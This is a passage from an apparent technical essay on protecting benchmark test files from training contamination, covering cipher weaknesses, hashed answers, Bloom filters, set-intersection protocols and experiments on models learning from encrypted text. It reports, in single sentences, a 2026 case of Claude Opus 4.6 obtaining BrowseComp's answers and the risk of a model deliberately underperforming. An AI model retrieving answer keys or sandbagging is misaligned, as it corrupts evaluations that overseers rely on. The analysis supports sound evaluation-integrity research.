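An observer with no candidate question can exploit the repeating key. In a question of 590 characters, each byte of the key encrypts about 18 characters, spaced 32 apart. The observer tries all 256 values for that byte and keeps those that turn all 18 into letters, spaces or punctuation. Several values will probably remain, but adjacent characters must also form words, which narrows the choice. A 2026 cryptography assignment at UC San Diego asks students to break a cipher of this kind by decrypting a Base64 message encrypted with XOR and recovering a secret token from it.

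How much a recovered key reveals depends on whether all the records share a canary. Each record has its own canary field, so the canaries can be the same or different. A note on a change to the MMBrowseComp data file reads "update canary string", in the singular, which is weak evidence that its records share one. Inspect Evals' description of BrowseComp doesn't make clear whether its records do. MMSearch-Plus, whose program derives its key in the same way, uses one canary for the whole set.

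If the records share a canary, an observer who knows the first 32 bytes of one question and can tell which entry it is can read the whole file. An observer who knows no question has far more text to work with, because in a file the size of BrowseComp each byte of the key would encrypt more than 23,000 characters instead of about 18. Equal answers would also have equal encodings, as with any deterministic cipher under one key. Questions that open with "What is the " would again share their first 16 Base64 characters, though those characters would depend on the key.

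The encrypted video addresses in MMSearch-Plus would be a particular weakness if its canary were secret. Standard YouTube addresses all start with the same 32 characters, which is also the length of the key. If even one record contained such an address, an observer could recover the key by trying those characters on each encrypted address and checking each resulting key by decrypting the other records.

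If each record has its own canary, the leaks between records disappear. Two records with the answer "1987" look unrelated, and knowing one question exposes only its own record. Within a record, the key still cancels between question and answer, and an observer can still test whether a long enough candidate question is in the file.

A builder could go further and draw a new random canary for every text. The question and answer would then have different keys, and the encoding would be randomised, but it would still fail IND-CPA. An observer could submit 64 copies of the letter a as text 0, and 32 copies of a followed by 32 copies of b as text 1. They would then decode the Base64 and check whether the two halves of the challenge ciphertext match. The halves match for text 0 and differ for text 1, so the observer wins every time without querying the encoder.

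## Hashed answers, overlap checks and weaker guarantees

A builder sometimes needs a deterministic encoding, for example to find duplicate items without decoding them or to let other people check an answer against a published hash. A deterministic scheme can't pass IND-CPA, but a weaker guarantee might be good enough. Cryptographers have worked out two such guarantees in detail, one for public-key schemes and one for secret-key schemes.

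### Texts too unpredictable to guess

The public-key guarantee comes from *Deterministic and Efficiently Searchable Encryption* (Bellare, Boldyreva and O'Neill, 2007), a paper on encrypted databases. With the randomised schemes of the time, a search had to go through every record. A deterministic scheme lets the owner encrypt the search term and look it up in an index, about as fast as searching plain text.

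With deterministic public-key encryption, however, anyone with the public key can check guesses by encrypting them. If they know that a ciphertext hides one of ten texts, they can encrypt all ten and see which one matches. No deterministic public-key scheme can prevent this, so the guarantee, called PRIV, covers only texts that are hard to guess, as measured by min-entropy. A text has at least μ bits of min-entropy if no single value has a probability above 1 in 2^μ. A coin toss has 1 bit, a random pick from a list of 10,000 names has about 13, and a random 128-bit key has 128.

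The PRIV game has two players on the attacking side, who can't communicate once it starts.

1. A sampler, who doesn't know the public key, draws a list of texts and notes a fact about them.
2. A guesser receives the public key and the encoded list, and tries to state the fact.
3. In a control run, the guesser receives the encoding of another list, drawn independently in the same way, and again tries to state the fact about the original list.

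The advantage is how much more often the guesser is right in the real run than in the control run. A scheme passes if this advantage is negligible for every efficient sampler and guesser, provided the sampler's texts have high min-entropy. Equal texts must appear in the same positions in every list the sampler might draw, so a scheme can reveal which entries are equal and still pass. The sampler can't know the public key, because it could then make the ciphertext the fact to be guessed, and the guesser could simply copy it.

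The hybrid argument, which extended IND-CPA from one item to a whole list, fails for PRIV. Bellare and colleagues report that a scheme can satisfy PRIV for single texts and still fail it for lists of related texts, so they define the game over lists.

Their simplest construction, encrypt-with-hash, makes a randomised scheme deterministic. The sender hashes the public key together with the text and uses the hash in place of the scheme's random bits, so the same text always gives the same ciphertext. The receiver decrypts as usual, then encrypts the result again and checks that it matches the ciphertext received.

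If the randomised scheme passes IND-CPA, the new one passes PRIV, provided one treats the hash as a perfectly random function (a common idealisation). Leaving out a negligible term, the bound is

PRIV advantage ≤ e + 2qv / 2^μ

where e is the best advantage against the original scheme, q is the number of hashes the attacker computes, and v is the number of texts. For 500 texts with 128 bits of min-entropy and a trillion hashes, the second term is about 3 in 10^24. For 500 answers that each come from a list of 10,000 equally likely names, it reaches 1 after ten hashes, and the bound no longer promises anything. (The theorem is published, but these figures are derived from it.)

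The same paper analyses a compromise in which the sender encrypts the text with a randomised scheme and attaches a short hash of it as a tag. If the tag is short enough, different texts often share one, so a match is weak evidence that a particular text is present. Applying this to a test file makes the membership test deliberately imprecise. An 8-bit tag has only 256 possible values, so a question that is missing from a file of 500 items still matches at least one tag about 86% of the time. This reduces the membership test's advantage from 1 to about 0.14, but with 16-bit tags the advantage is 0.99. False matches also affect honest users, since a developer who filtered training data on 8-bit tags would discard most unrelated documents too.

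### A scheme that leaks only equality and length

The secret-key guarantee is deterministic authenticated encryption. Rogaway and Shrimpton (2007) defined it in *Deterministic Authenticated-Encryption*, the full version of a 2006 conference paper. They defined it for key wrapping, which means encrypting one cryptographic key under another. Practitioners wanted to do this without a nonce, a value used for only one encryption.

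The observer in this game can query an encoder and a decoder. Either both are real, or the encoder returns random strings of the right length and the decoder rejects everything. The observer has to tell which, and may not repeat a query, which rules out the repeat-query attack. If a scheme passes, the encodings of different texts look like unrelated random strings, so an observer can see only which texts are equal and how long they are.

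Rogaway and Shrimpton's construction, SIV (for "synthetic initialisation vector"), uses two secret keys.

1. Compute a tag from the whole text with the first key. With AES the tag is 128 bits long.
2. Encrypt the text in an ordinary mode such as counter mode with the second key, using the tag as the starting value.
3. Output the tag followed by the ciphertext.

Changing any character in the text changes the tag and the whole output. The Peru and Cuba questions, which share their first encrypted block in electronic codebook mode, would have unrelated ciphertexts. The tag also protects against tampering. The receiver recomputes it after decrypting and rejects the text if it doesn't match, so someone who changes an answer from B to C has a negligible chance of going undetected. A builder wouldn't need to write any of this from scratch, because IETF's *Synthetic Initialization Vector (SIV) Authenticated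 Encryption Using the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* specifies the method for general use.

SIV can also mix an unencrypted header into the tag. A builder could use the entry number as the header, though this use is an inference from the scheme and not something Rogaway and Shrimpton propose. Two entries with the answer C would then have different encodings, so nobody could work out the answer key by counting how often each string appears.

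### Why neither guarantee covers membership

PRIV protects texts that the attacker can't guess, but someone who asks whether the Peru question is in a test file already has that question. For this person, an entry that hides either the Peru question or the Cuba question has at most one bit of min-entropy. They can encode the Peru question, compare the result with the entry, and always tell which question it hides. In the control run of the PRIV game they would be right half the time, so their PRIV advantage is 0.5. Bellare and colleagues use nearly the same example, with the texts 0 and 1, to show why their definition needs the min-entropy condition.

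PRIV is still useful to a builder who wants to protect the text. Someone who has never seen a long BrowseComp question has practically no chance of guessing it, so the encoding can hide the text from them while still letting anyone with a copy confirm that the question is present.

SIV fails at the same point if the observer has encoder access. The observer can ask for the encoding of the Peru question, a query the rules exclude, and look for it in the file. Without encoder access, the observer can't do this, and SIV gives a builder with a secret key about as much protection as a deterministic cipher can.

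### Publishing the question and hashing the answer

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a benchmark format for dangerous subjects such as bioterrorism, where an ordinary benchmark would be a public FAQ with correct answers. In a hashmark, the questions are in clear text but the answers are hashed.

1. Several experts write questions and answers. They hash each answer with a slow hash function, using the question as the salt, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor.
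2. The auditor sends each expert the questions from all the other experts.
3. The experts answer the questions they can, hash their answers in the same way, and return them.
4. The auditor drops questions that too few experts answered or on which the hashes disagree.
5. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.

To test a model, a developer collects its answers, hashes each one with its question, and compares the results with the published hashes.

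The protocol needs a deterministic encoding, so that equal answers to the same question give equal hashes and the auditor can see that two experts agree without reading either answer. It also needs exact answers, since "sulfuric acid" and "sulphuric acid" have unrelated hashes. Bricman suggests asking for answers such as a chemical's standard name or its structure in a standard notation.

The main attack is to hash candidate answers until one matches. Security engineers call this a dictionary attack and know it from its use against stolen password files. The attack never inverts the hash function, so choosing a function that is harder to invert doesn't help. Its difficulty depends only on the number of candidates and how much computation each hash takes.

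Salting each hash with the question stops an attacker from hashing a million common answers once and looking them up in every published hashmark. The attacker has to hash them again for each question. The salt also gives "yes" a different hash for every question, so an attacker can't count repeated answers. It doesn't slow an attack on a single question, because the salt is printed next to the hash.

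Slow hashing is meant to do that. Bricman's example uses Argon2id, a password-hashing function, with settings that take about a minute per hash on one core of a consumer processor and 100 MiB of memory. The times in this table are for trying every candidate at that rate. An attacker who tries them in random order needs about half as long on average.

| Answer | Candidates | One core | 1,000 cores |
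|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| A year from 1900 to 2026 | 127 | About 2 hours | 1 minute |
| A name from a list | 10,000 | About 7 days | 10 minutes |
| A seven-digit code | 10 million | About 19 years | About 7 days |

Bricman names yes/no questions as a weakness and asks for answers that are "obscure, yet unambiguous". These requirements are hard to meet together because an unambiguous answer often comes from a standard list, such as the names of known chemicals, and an attacker can try every entry.

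Making the hash even slower doesn't fix this, because it slows honest developers and attackers by the same factor. An honest developer computes one hash per question, which already takes more than eight hours on one core for a 500-question hashmark. An attacker with a list of 10,000 candidate answers computes 10,000 hashes per question. For a yes/no question the attacker computes only two, so to make an attacker spend a year on one, the auditor would have to make every honest developer spend six months on it.

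A language model reduces the attacker's work further. Suppose a model's first answer is wrong most of the time, but the correct one is usually among its hundred best guesses. The attacker has the model rank the 10,000 candidates and hashes them in that order. This usually finds the answer within 100 minutes on one core, while hashing the full list would take a week. Bricman calls this "likelihood prioritization" and concedes that slow hashing and salting are his only defences. He replies that a hashmark only has to make the attack less attractive than other ways of finding the answer, and that a model which ranks the right answer highly already contains part of the knowledge. I find the second reply only partly reassuring, because a hundred suggestions are of limited use to someone who can't tell which is right, and an attacker can use the hash to check each one.

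Bricman explains that an attacker can work out which of a model's answers are correct even if the scoring reveals only how many are. The attacker submits a full set of answers, changes one, and submits again. If the score drops, the original answer was right. Bricman also considers encrypting later questions under a key derived from earlier answers, but such a key is only as hard to guess as those answers.

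The remaining weaknesses he lists have little to do with encoding. A developer can misreport the result, a model can deliberately answer badly, and the published questions may draw attention to subjects better left alone.

### Comparing fragments without exchanging the text

The same property that lets an attacker confirm a guess also lets a developer search training data for test items without receiving them in plain text.

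Most developers who report overlap have compared plain text on their own machines. The usual method splits the test and training data into short runs of words or characters, called n-grams, and looks for matches. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined the leading models of 30 developers. Outsiders could learn something useful about overlap for nine of them, four because their training data was open and five because their developers had published their methods and results. Zhang and colleagues also proposed a standard set of scripts for all developers to run. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the effort stalled because developers had little incentive to take part.

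The method works when the test is public. If the test is hidden, an evaluator could hash every run of 13 words in it and send the hashes to the developer, who would hash its own data the same way and look for matches. This variant is hypothetical, but it shows what the hashes reveal.

If one fragment matches, the developer knows 13 consecutive words of a hidden question. The next fragment consists of the last 12 of these words and one new one, so the developer can try every word in a dictionary of 50,000 until a hash matches, then repeat this for the next word. An ordinary computer can compute millions of SHA-256 hashes a second, so recovering a 100-word question would take seconds. The fragments that don't match are also at risk, because the developer can keep the hashes and test them against any text it acquires later.

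Slow hashing doesn't help here because a training set contains billions of fragments. At one hash per minute, a single core would take about 28,500 years to hash 15 billion fragments.

### A Bloom filter over the training data

Developers can also publish a hashed record of the training data and let others check it. Marone and Van Durme (*Data Portraits*, 2023) built such a record for the Pile, a large public collection of training text. The record uses a Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing whether something is in a set.

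A Bloom filter is a row of m bits, initially all 0, and k hash functions that each turn a fragment into a position in the row. Adding a fragment sets the bits at its k positions to 1. Testing a fragment checks the bits at its k positions. If any bit is 0, the fragment is not in the set, so a Bloom filter never gives false negatives. If all are 1, the fragment is probably in the set, but other fragments may have set those bits, which would make the result a false positive.

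The standard formula for the false-positive rate follows in two steps. Adding n fragments sets a bit kn times, each time at an effectively random position. The chance that a particular bit is still 0 is (1 - 1/m)^(kn), which is close to e^(-kn/m). A false positive requires k bits that are all 1, so

false-positive rate ≈ (1 - e^(-kn/m))^k

Marone and Van Durme use about 14 bits per fragment. With ten hash functions, close to the best number for that size, the formula gives a false-positive rate of about 1.2 in 1,000, close to the 1 in 1,000 they report. Their filter is 27 GB, about 3% the size of the text. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would need 36 GB.

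The overlap check stores the Pile's text in consecutive, non-overlapping pieces of 50 characters. The user then tests every run of 50 characters in a document, so it doesn't matter where the stored pieces begin. Any copied passage of at least 99 characters must contain at least one complete stored piece. The formula for expected matches gives about 11 for a question of 590 characters, roughly the BrowseComp average, if the Pile contained it. The Peru question has only 28 characters, so it could never match. A single match may be an accident, but the chance of two accidental matches exactly 50 characters apart is about 1 in a million, and longer chains are even less likely.

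To test the filter, Marone and Van Durme checked passages from the Pile and newspaper articles written after its release. Requiring a chain of matches that covered 90% of a passage separated the two groups perfectly. They then searched the Pile for known test sets and found a complete document from a 2020 translation test between English and Inuktitut. XSum, a set of news summaries, had an overlap of 40%, but it draws on BBC articles that are easy to scrape, so the overlap doesn't show that anyone had copied the test file. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on an open model for writing code, describes a similar 26 GB filter that users can query to check whether generated code is copied from the model's training data.

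A Bloom filter of this kind is a deterministic encoding without a key. Someone with a candidate fragment has an advantage of about 0.999 (1 minus the false-positive rate). The tool is meant to let people check for known text, so this isn't a flaw for a developer who wants to be transparent. Marone and Van Durme suggest that companies could publish such filters without revealing the training text. The filter mostly protects against reconstruction. Because the stored pieces don't overlap, an attacker who knows one has to guess the next 50 characters at once rather than letter by letter. Marone and Van Durme acknowledge that hashing stops protecting text when an attacker can list all the possibilities. A language model that predicts likely continuations should make such lists shorter.

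### What private set intersection would hide

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method for comparing two lists without exchanging hashes that anyone can test. Each party brings a list, and one or both learn which entries the lists share, or only how many. In one standard protocol, an evaluator with a hidden test and a developer with a training set would proceed as follows.

1. The evaluator turns each fragment into a number h with a hash function, raises it to a secret power a (in arithmetic modulo a large prime), and sends the results.
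2. The developer raises each of these to its own secret power b, shuffles them, and returns them. It also sends its own fragments, each raised to the power b.
3. The evaluator raises the developer's fragments to the power a and counts the matches.

A fragment that both parties have gives the same number whichever exponent is applied first, because (h^a)^b = (h^b)^a. The evaluator therefore learns how many fragments overlap. If the developer returns the evaluator's numbers without shuffling them, the evaluator also learns which fragments overlap.

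The numbers are still deterministic within a run, but nobody can produce them alone. The developer would need the power a to test a new guess against the evaluator's list, so it can't run a dictionary attack on its own or extend a known fragment word by word. In terms of the IND-CPA game, the protocol removes the encoder access that plain hashes give everyone.

Both parties still learn the size of the other's list, and neither can be sure that the other's list is honest. For example, an evaluator can add any text they are curious about. If they learn only the total number of matches, they can run the protocol twice with one fragment changed, the same method that defeats a hashmark with a hidden score. A developer would have to limit the number of runs.

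No published contamination check seems to use private set intersection. The closest work may be *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (2024), which deals with duplicates in training data that several parties hold privately. A 2014 work it cites scales private set intersection to lists of a billion entries. The Pile filter holds roughly 15 billion, judging by its size, and current training sets are much larger, so the computing resources required may partly explain why no such check has been published.

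A simpler arrangement works when the evaluator doesn't mind sharing the test. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) indexes the benchmark, so a company can run the check on its own data without disclosing anything. One workstation compared 12.9 billion fragments with 4,027 problems using about 6 GB of memory. The share of test problems in the low-overlap group rose from 33% with 8-unit fragments to 98.8% with 15-unit fragments, so an overlap figure means little unless the developer also reports the fragment length.

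### Recent work on proving what is in the data

All these checks require an outsider to trust that the developer ran them on the real training set. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) aims to remove the need for that trust. While a model trains, its software writes a signed record of each step, including hashes of the data, and recomputes a random 1% of the steps to catch cheating. A verifier can then check whether a given passage was in the training data, and can also confirm that it was not. Keeping the record made training a model with 2 billion parameters take at most 1.19 times as long.

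A complete, verified record could at least rule out exact copies above the minimum length. This is an improvement on ordinary contamination checks, which, as Angulo and colleagues point out, can detect contamination but never confirm its absence.

The privacy of the record is less convincing. Liu and Sharma hash every window of L tokens (the word pieces that a model reads), and neighbouring windows overlap in all but one token. This brings back the extension attack that Marone and Van Durme avoid. The formula they print for the hash may leak even more. It treats the tokens as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluated at a base a modulo a prime p. If H1 and H2 are the hashes of neighbouring windows, then

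H2 - a × H1 = (token that enters) - a^L × (token that leaves), modulo p

Given an ordered list of hashes, an observer who knows a and p can try each of the roughly 100,000 possible tokens as the one that leaves the window between one hash and the next. If p is large enough, only the correct guess yields a valid token entering the window. The observer could therefore read much of the text without having a candidate to test. This attack is derived from the printed formula, not from a published source, and it wouldn't apply directly if outsiders saw only the Bloom filter in which the project's website stores the hashes.

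Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could reduce such leaks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has the trainer hash every example, combine the hashes in a tree, and publish only the top hash. The trainer can later prove that the examples used in a training step belong to that dataset without revealing which ones they are. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to let a company show that it correctly ran a statistical test for whether a model was trained on a text, while keeping the model secret. The test can still give a wrong answer even when it is run correctly.

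Exact hashes also miss every paraphrase and translation, with or without a private protocol. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a way to compare texts by meaning. In its evaluation, each party has a private set of short abstracts, and the task is to find which of 14 subject categories occur in every set. Finding a reworded test question among billions of documents would require a much finer comparison.

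An overlap check could also run in a sealed computing environment, like the one in the pilot that Isaac and colleagues describe. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the pilot's chip encrypts everything in memory, and that both parties verify which software is running before they send anything in. They have to trust that the chip maker and the cloud provider won't collude. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes a similar set-up. Both projects use the environment to run tests, but for an overlap check, the developer and the evaluator would send in their plain text. Software that both had approved would compare it by any method they liked, including by meaning, and release only the agreed result.

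## What a model can learn from encoded text

An encoded test file can appear in a language model's training data or in its prompt. During training, the model learns to predict each token from the text before it, and any regularity in the encoded text can improve those predictions. A string that always appears in the same surroundings is one such regularity, even if nobody knows what it stands for.

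### Names under a deterministic cipher

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Pretraining on Encrypted Synthetic Data for Privacy-Preserving LLMs*, wanted a model to learn from private documents without revealing the names in them to the company training it. They encrypted names and other personal details with AES in electronic codebook (ECB) mode, wrote the result in Base64, and added a label such as "Person". They left the rest of the text readable. Anyone with the key can encrypt the names in a question the same way and decrypt the names in the model's answer.

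Liu and colleagues chose ECB mode because it is deterministic. One of their questions asks which parent has custody of a child under a divorce agreement. A model can match a parent's name in the question to the same name in the case file without decoding it, if both have become the same string. They argue that a randomised mode such as CBC would make this impossible, because each mention of a person would become a different string.

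The original documents contained only about 65,000 tokens, so Liu and colleagues had other language models use them to write 10 to 30 million tokens of synthetic questions, answers and descriptions of relationships. They continued training Qwen2.5-7B on Chinese court cases and Llama 3 8B on articles from QuALITY, an English reading-comprehension test. In this table, the models trained on encrypted data answered questions with encrypted names, and the others answered questions with plain names.

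| Further training | Court cases, 72 questions | Articles, 125 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.424 |
| Original documents, plain | 0.33 | 0.488 |
| Original documents, encrypted | 0.402 | 0.424 |
| Synthetic data, plain | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Synthetic data, encrypted | 0.611 | 0.592 |

For the court cases, "encrypted" in the last row means that Liu and colleagues encrypted only names and locations. When they also encrypted dates, phone numbers and other personal details, the score fell to 0.569.

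Converted to numbers of correct answers, the court-case scores are 28 for the untrained model, 49 after training on plain synthetic data and 44 after training on encrypted synthetic data. With so few questions, the gap of five between the two trained models could easily be chance, but the gain of 16 from encrypted synthetic data is harder to explain that way. The ideal comparison would be the untrained model's score on encrypted questions, which the table doesn't include. The model trained on encrypted originals is a reasonable substitute, and it scored barely higher than the untrained model.

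The encrypted-data model also reproduced the strings accurately, even though a three-character Chinese name becomes 24 characters of Base64 in this scheme. Liu and colleagues decrypted all 1,236 encrypted names and locations in the model's court-case answers and found 36 errors, about 3%. When all personal details were encrypted, there were 72 errors. Of these, 67 were genuine ciphertexts copied from the wrong article, and five could not be decoded.

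When Liu and colleagues asked the encrypted-data model the court-case questions in plaintext, it did no better than the untrained model. The same was true of 35 QuALITY questions that contain names. They had also checked that the court-case questions depend on personal details. With those details masked, even the model trained on plain synthetic data scored 0.263, about the same as random guessing. They conclude that the encrypted-data model can't connect a name with its ciphertext. I think that is probably right, though samples this small could hide a modest gain.

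A person with the encrypted training data is in a better position. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ECB leaks "equality patterns and frequency information", so someone without the key can still see which cases involve the same person and how often. They also write that ECB provides no semantic security. They suggest SIV, the deterministic scheme of Rogaway and Shrimpton, as a stronger replacement and leave its effect on training to future work. For names, the change would probably make little difference. Most names fit into one 16-byte block, where ECB already reveals little beyond equality, and SIV reveals equality too. (This follows from the definitions and is not a finding of theirs.)

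They argue that CBC would prevent learning, but they didn't test a randomised cipher. Theorems about trainable encodings support a version of their claim.

Encrypting only the names also depends on finding them all. When Liu and colleagues generated the synthetic data first and encrypted it afterwards, about one personal detail stayed in plaintext for every 300 they encrypted. Each missed detail may let a reader or a model match a name to its ciphertext from the context. Liu and colleagues recommend encrypting the originals first and checking them by hand.

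The rows for the original documents matter most to a builder worried about stray copies of an encoded test file, because the synthetic data restated the originals at 150 to 460 times their length, while a crawled file might appear in the training data only a few times. Training on the encrypted originals alone brought no clear gain on either set of questions. This is limited evidence that a few encoded copies teach a model of this size very little, even if the evaluator later asks the questions in encrypted form.

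### Whole texts under a classical cipher

Kobashi, Uchiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Crypto-LLM*, enciphered every letter of the training text, not just the names. They used a polyalphabetic cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount taken from a repeating key. With the key 3, 6, 2, the word "cat" becomes "fgv", "icw" or "edz", depending on where in the key it begins. The cipher is deterministic, so a whole text always enciphers the same way under a given key, but a longer key gives each word more possible forms. The experiment therefore shows roughly how learning changes as it becomes harder to tell that two enciphered words are the same.

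Kobashi and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 551 million parameters from scratch, each on about 7.8 billion tokens of enciphered text and then on 2.6 billion tokens of ordinary English. They compared models trained with key lengths of 1, 10 and 100 with one that had plaintext in both stages and one that had only the second stage. They then tested all the models on seven English tests in plaintext. The table also gives the scores on one of these, ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

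| First stage | Average of seven tests | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 0.428 | 0.531 |
| Cipher, key length 1 | 0.375 | 0.457 |
| Cipher, key length 10 | 0.375 | 0.415 |
| Cipher, key length 100 | 0.348 | 0.400 |
| None | 0.348 | 0.365 |
| Random guessing | 0.357 | 0.250 |

So a model can learn something useful for English from text that contains no English words. But the averages are very close to random guessing, so I would put more weight on ARC-Easy, where every model scores clearly above chance.

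Kobashi and colleagues conclude that a key of length 100 removes the benefit. That conclusion depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which the model for that key length scored 0.387, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Without BoolQ, the averages are 0.361, 0.350 and 0.342 for the three key lengths, from shortest to longest, and 0.332 for the model with no first stage. On these averages, the benefit shrinks gradually as the key gets longer.

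During the enciphered stage, the models with longer keys eventually reached a lower loss than the plaintext model. Kobashi and colleagues take this as a sign that those models had learned the more complex patterns. The comparison is doubtful because each kind of text had its own tokeniser. Text enciphered with the longest key had nearly twice as many tokens per character as plaintext, and shorter tokens are generally easier to predict.

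The skill that carried over was general language ability, and a test file is far too small to add much to that. Kobashi and colleagues didn't try modern block or stream ciphers because they expected the output to be too random to learn from.

A model can memorise ciphertext even when it can't find a pattern in it. Christodoulou, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *MED*, got language models to memorise large blocks of encrypted text, including text encrypted with AES, without harming their ordinary performance. A randomised cipher therefore doesn't prevent a model from memorising the strings in an encoded test file, because the test's builder encrypts the file once and every copy on the web contains the same strings.

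### Reading an encoding in the prompt

Strong models can often read Base64 without help. *Base64Bench*, a benchmark from October 2025, tested models on encoding and decoding 1,700 strings of 34 kinds, from common words to long random keys. The models had no tools and little or no room for step-by-step reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the tasks exactly right, and GPT-5, on its lowest reasoning setting, got 65.8%. Counting answers at least 95% similar to the right one raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 91.6%.

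Models may have memorised some Base64, since the encoded forms of common words appear all over the web. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also perfectly decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters, which it can't have memorised. The smallest models decoded only some common words. A test question in English is easier to decode than a random string, and one or two wrong letters rarely hide its meaning, so Base64 probably conceals very little from a strong model that has the encoded text in its prompt.

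*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 correctly decoded a shift-cipher sentence when the letters were shifted by 13 places, but turned "if they don't come" into "if there isn't cake" when the shift was 2. A shift of 13 is about 60 times more common than a shift of 2 in internet text. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o. When told the size of the shift, GPT-4o decoded all 25 of their texts of ordinary English words at a shift of 3, but only 68% at a shift of 9. On nonsense words it scored between 28% and 40%. They suggest that the model had memorised how common words look under common shifts.

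Qwen2.5-7B decoded none of Musawi and Lu's ciphers correctly, yet it learned from encrypted names in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. A model can evidently learn from encoded text without being able to decode even a simple cipher, because it only needs to recognise a string when it appears again.

Reasoning models do better because they can work through a text letter by letter, though this is slow. In *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026), GPT-5 got 40% of Morse code and shift cipher tasks exactly right, using about 10,000 tokens per task. Its answers were on average 96% similar to the correct answers, which would usually be close enough to understand a test question. GPT-4 used about 550 tokens per task and got 25% exactly right, with an average similarity of only 50%.

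Ciphers with less familiar rules are harder for models to decrypt. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on working out a cipher from three examples and then decrypting a new text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, got 83% right with a shift of 13 but 2% with the Vigenère cipher, a polyalphabetic cipher like the one Kobashi and colleagues used. The best score of any model on Vigenère was 7%.

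Most of these figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, and current models probably do better. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) reports an informal test with a single message, in which even chat models without extended thinking could read text shifted by 13 letters.

A secret substitution that follows no simple rule still hides text well from a model that has only the prompt. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to undo an unknown letter substitution in an unknown language. Given enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, it consistently guessed English. However, another observer with enough ciphertext can break such a substitution by counting letters.

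BrowseComp encodes its data with XOR, using a public key. To read the data without tools, a model would have to compute a SHA-256 digest exactly, which is a much longer calculation than decoding Base64. But many evaluations give the model tools, as did the 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 obtained BrowseComp's answers, so a model's unaided skill doesn't limit what it can read.

### Recalling in plaintext what training showed only in code

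For an encoded file to contaminate an evaluation, a model would have to learn an item from its encoded form alone during training and then use it when an evaluator asks the question in plaintext. There is plenty of evidence that models can read encodings in a prompt, but very little that they can use encoded training data this way.

An experiment at OpenAI shows how to tell recall from decoding. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite emails, some of which came with a secret four-digit code that the model had to repeat at the end of its answer. The code appeared in the prompt's email as plain text, in a transformed version, or not at all. After training, they removed the code from the prompt or replaced it with a different one. A model that still gives the original code has memorised it, while one that gives the new code is taking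 it from the prompt.

Models that had always seen the code in the prompt learned to copy it, and often couldn't recall it once it was removed, even after many repetitions. They memorised it much more readily when it was missing from the prompt or present only under a complex transformation. A leaked document with an encoded question and a plain answer could therefore be worse than it looks, because a model that can't decode the question may learn to associate the encoded string with the answer. But the answers in this experiment were always in plaintext, so the results don't show what happens when the answer appears in training only in encoded form.

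The nearest positive evidence comes from translation. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and then tested them on the English originals. All four scored higher as they trained on more of the Arabic test material. Mistral 7B rose from 0.577 to 0.690 and a small Llama model from 0.332 to 0.431, but Qwen rose only from 0.553 to 0.581. Two standard methods for detecting contamination from a model's behaviour mostly missed the exposure. Results were mixed on XQuAD, a test that gives the model a passage containing the answer, and Mistral's score collapsed at full exposure. An earlier paper, *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), reported gains of 5% to 10% on MMLU from translated test items.

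A model can therefore carry an answer from one form of a question to another when it understands both. These models had already read a great deal of Arabic, and a translation isn't encrypted. Base64 might behave a little like a foreign language for a model that reads it well, but I wouldn't assume that the gains carry over. The comparison doesn't hold for AES under a secret key, because the model can't connect the two forms unless a plain copy appears in a similar context.

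*Crypto-LLM* contains weak evidence that models can transfer what they learn from enciphered text to plaintext. Kobashi and colleagues trained their models for ten extra epochs on passages that contained personal names, then had each model choose the missing name in a plaintext passage from 1,000 candidates. In 1,000 attempts, the model with key length 1 was right 16 times and the model with key length 100 was right 7 times, compared with 4 for the model without an enciphered stage and 68 for the model trained on plaintext throughout. The 12 extra correct answers with key length 1 might reflect recall across the cipher, but that model was also better at English in general, which would help it guess which name fits.

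Enciphering a prompt also keeps a model from using what it learned in plaintext. Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026), in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, showed models sentences in an unnamed language with English translations. From 16 sentence pairs per language, Gemma 4 named 64% of 127 Latin-script languages, and GPT-5.6 Luna named about 80%. After a letter substitution, the figures fell to 0% and at most 4%, respectively. With an earlier version of the cipher, which only shuffled each language's own letters, Qwen3.6 still named between three and nine languages per run because the set of accented letters revealed them.

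Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on Base64 copies of a test and then asks it the questions in plaintext, which is the case that matters most to benchmark builders. It wouldn't be difficult to repeat the MATH experiment of Schaeffer and colleagues with Base64 copies of the test instead of plaintext ones, but the models would need to be larger, since small ones can't read Base64.

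On current evidence, a strong cipher with a secret key very probably keeps encoded copies of test items from raising a model's score on the plaintext versions. It is still unclear whether the same is true of Base64 and common shift ciphers, which large models can read. If a training pipeline decodes such text automatically, the model's own ability to read it is irrelevant.

### The tested model has to see the question

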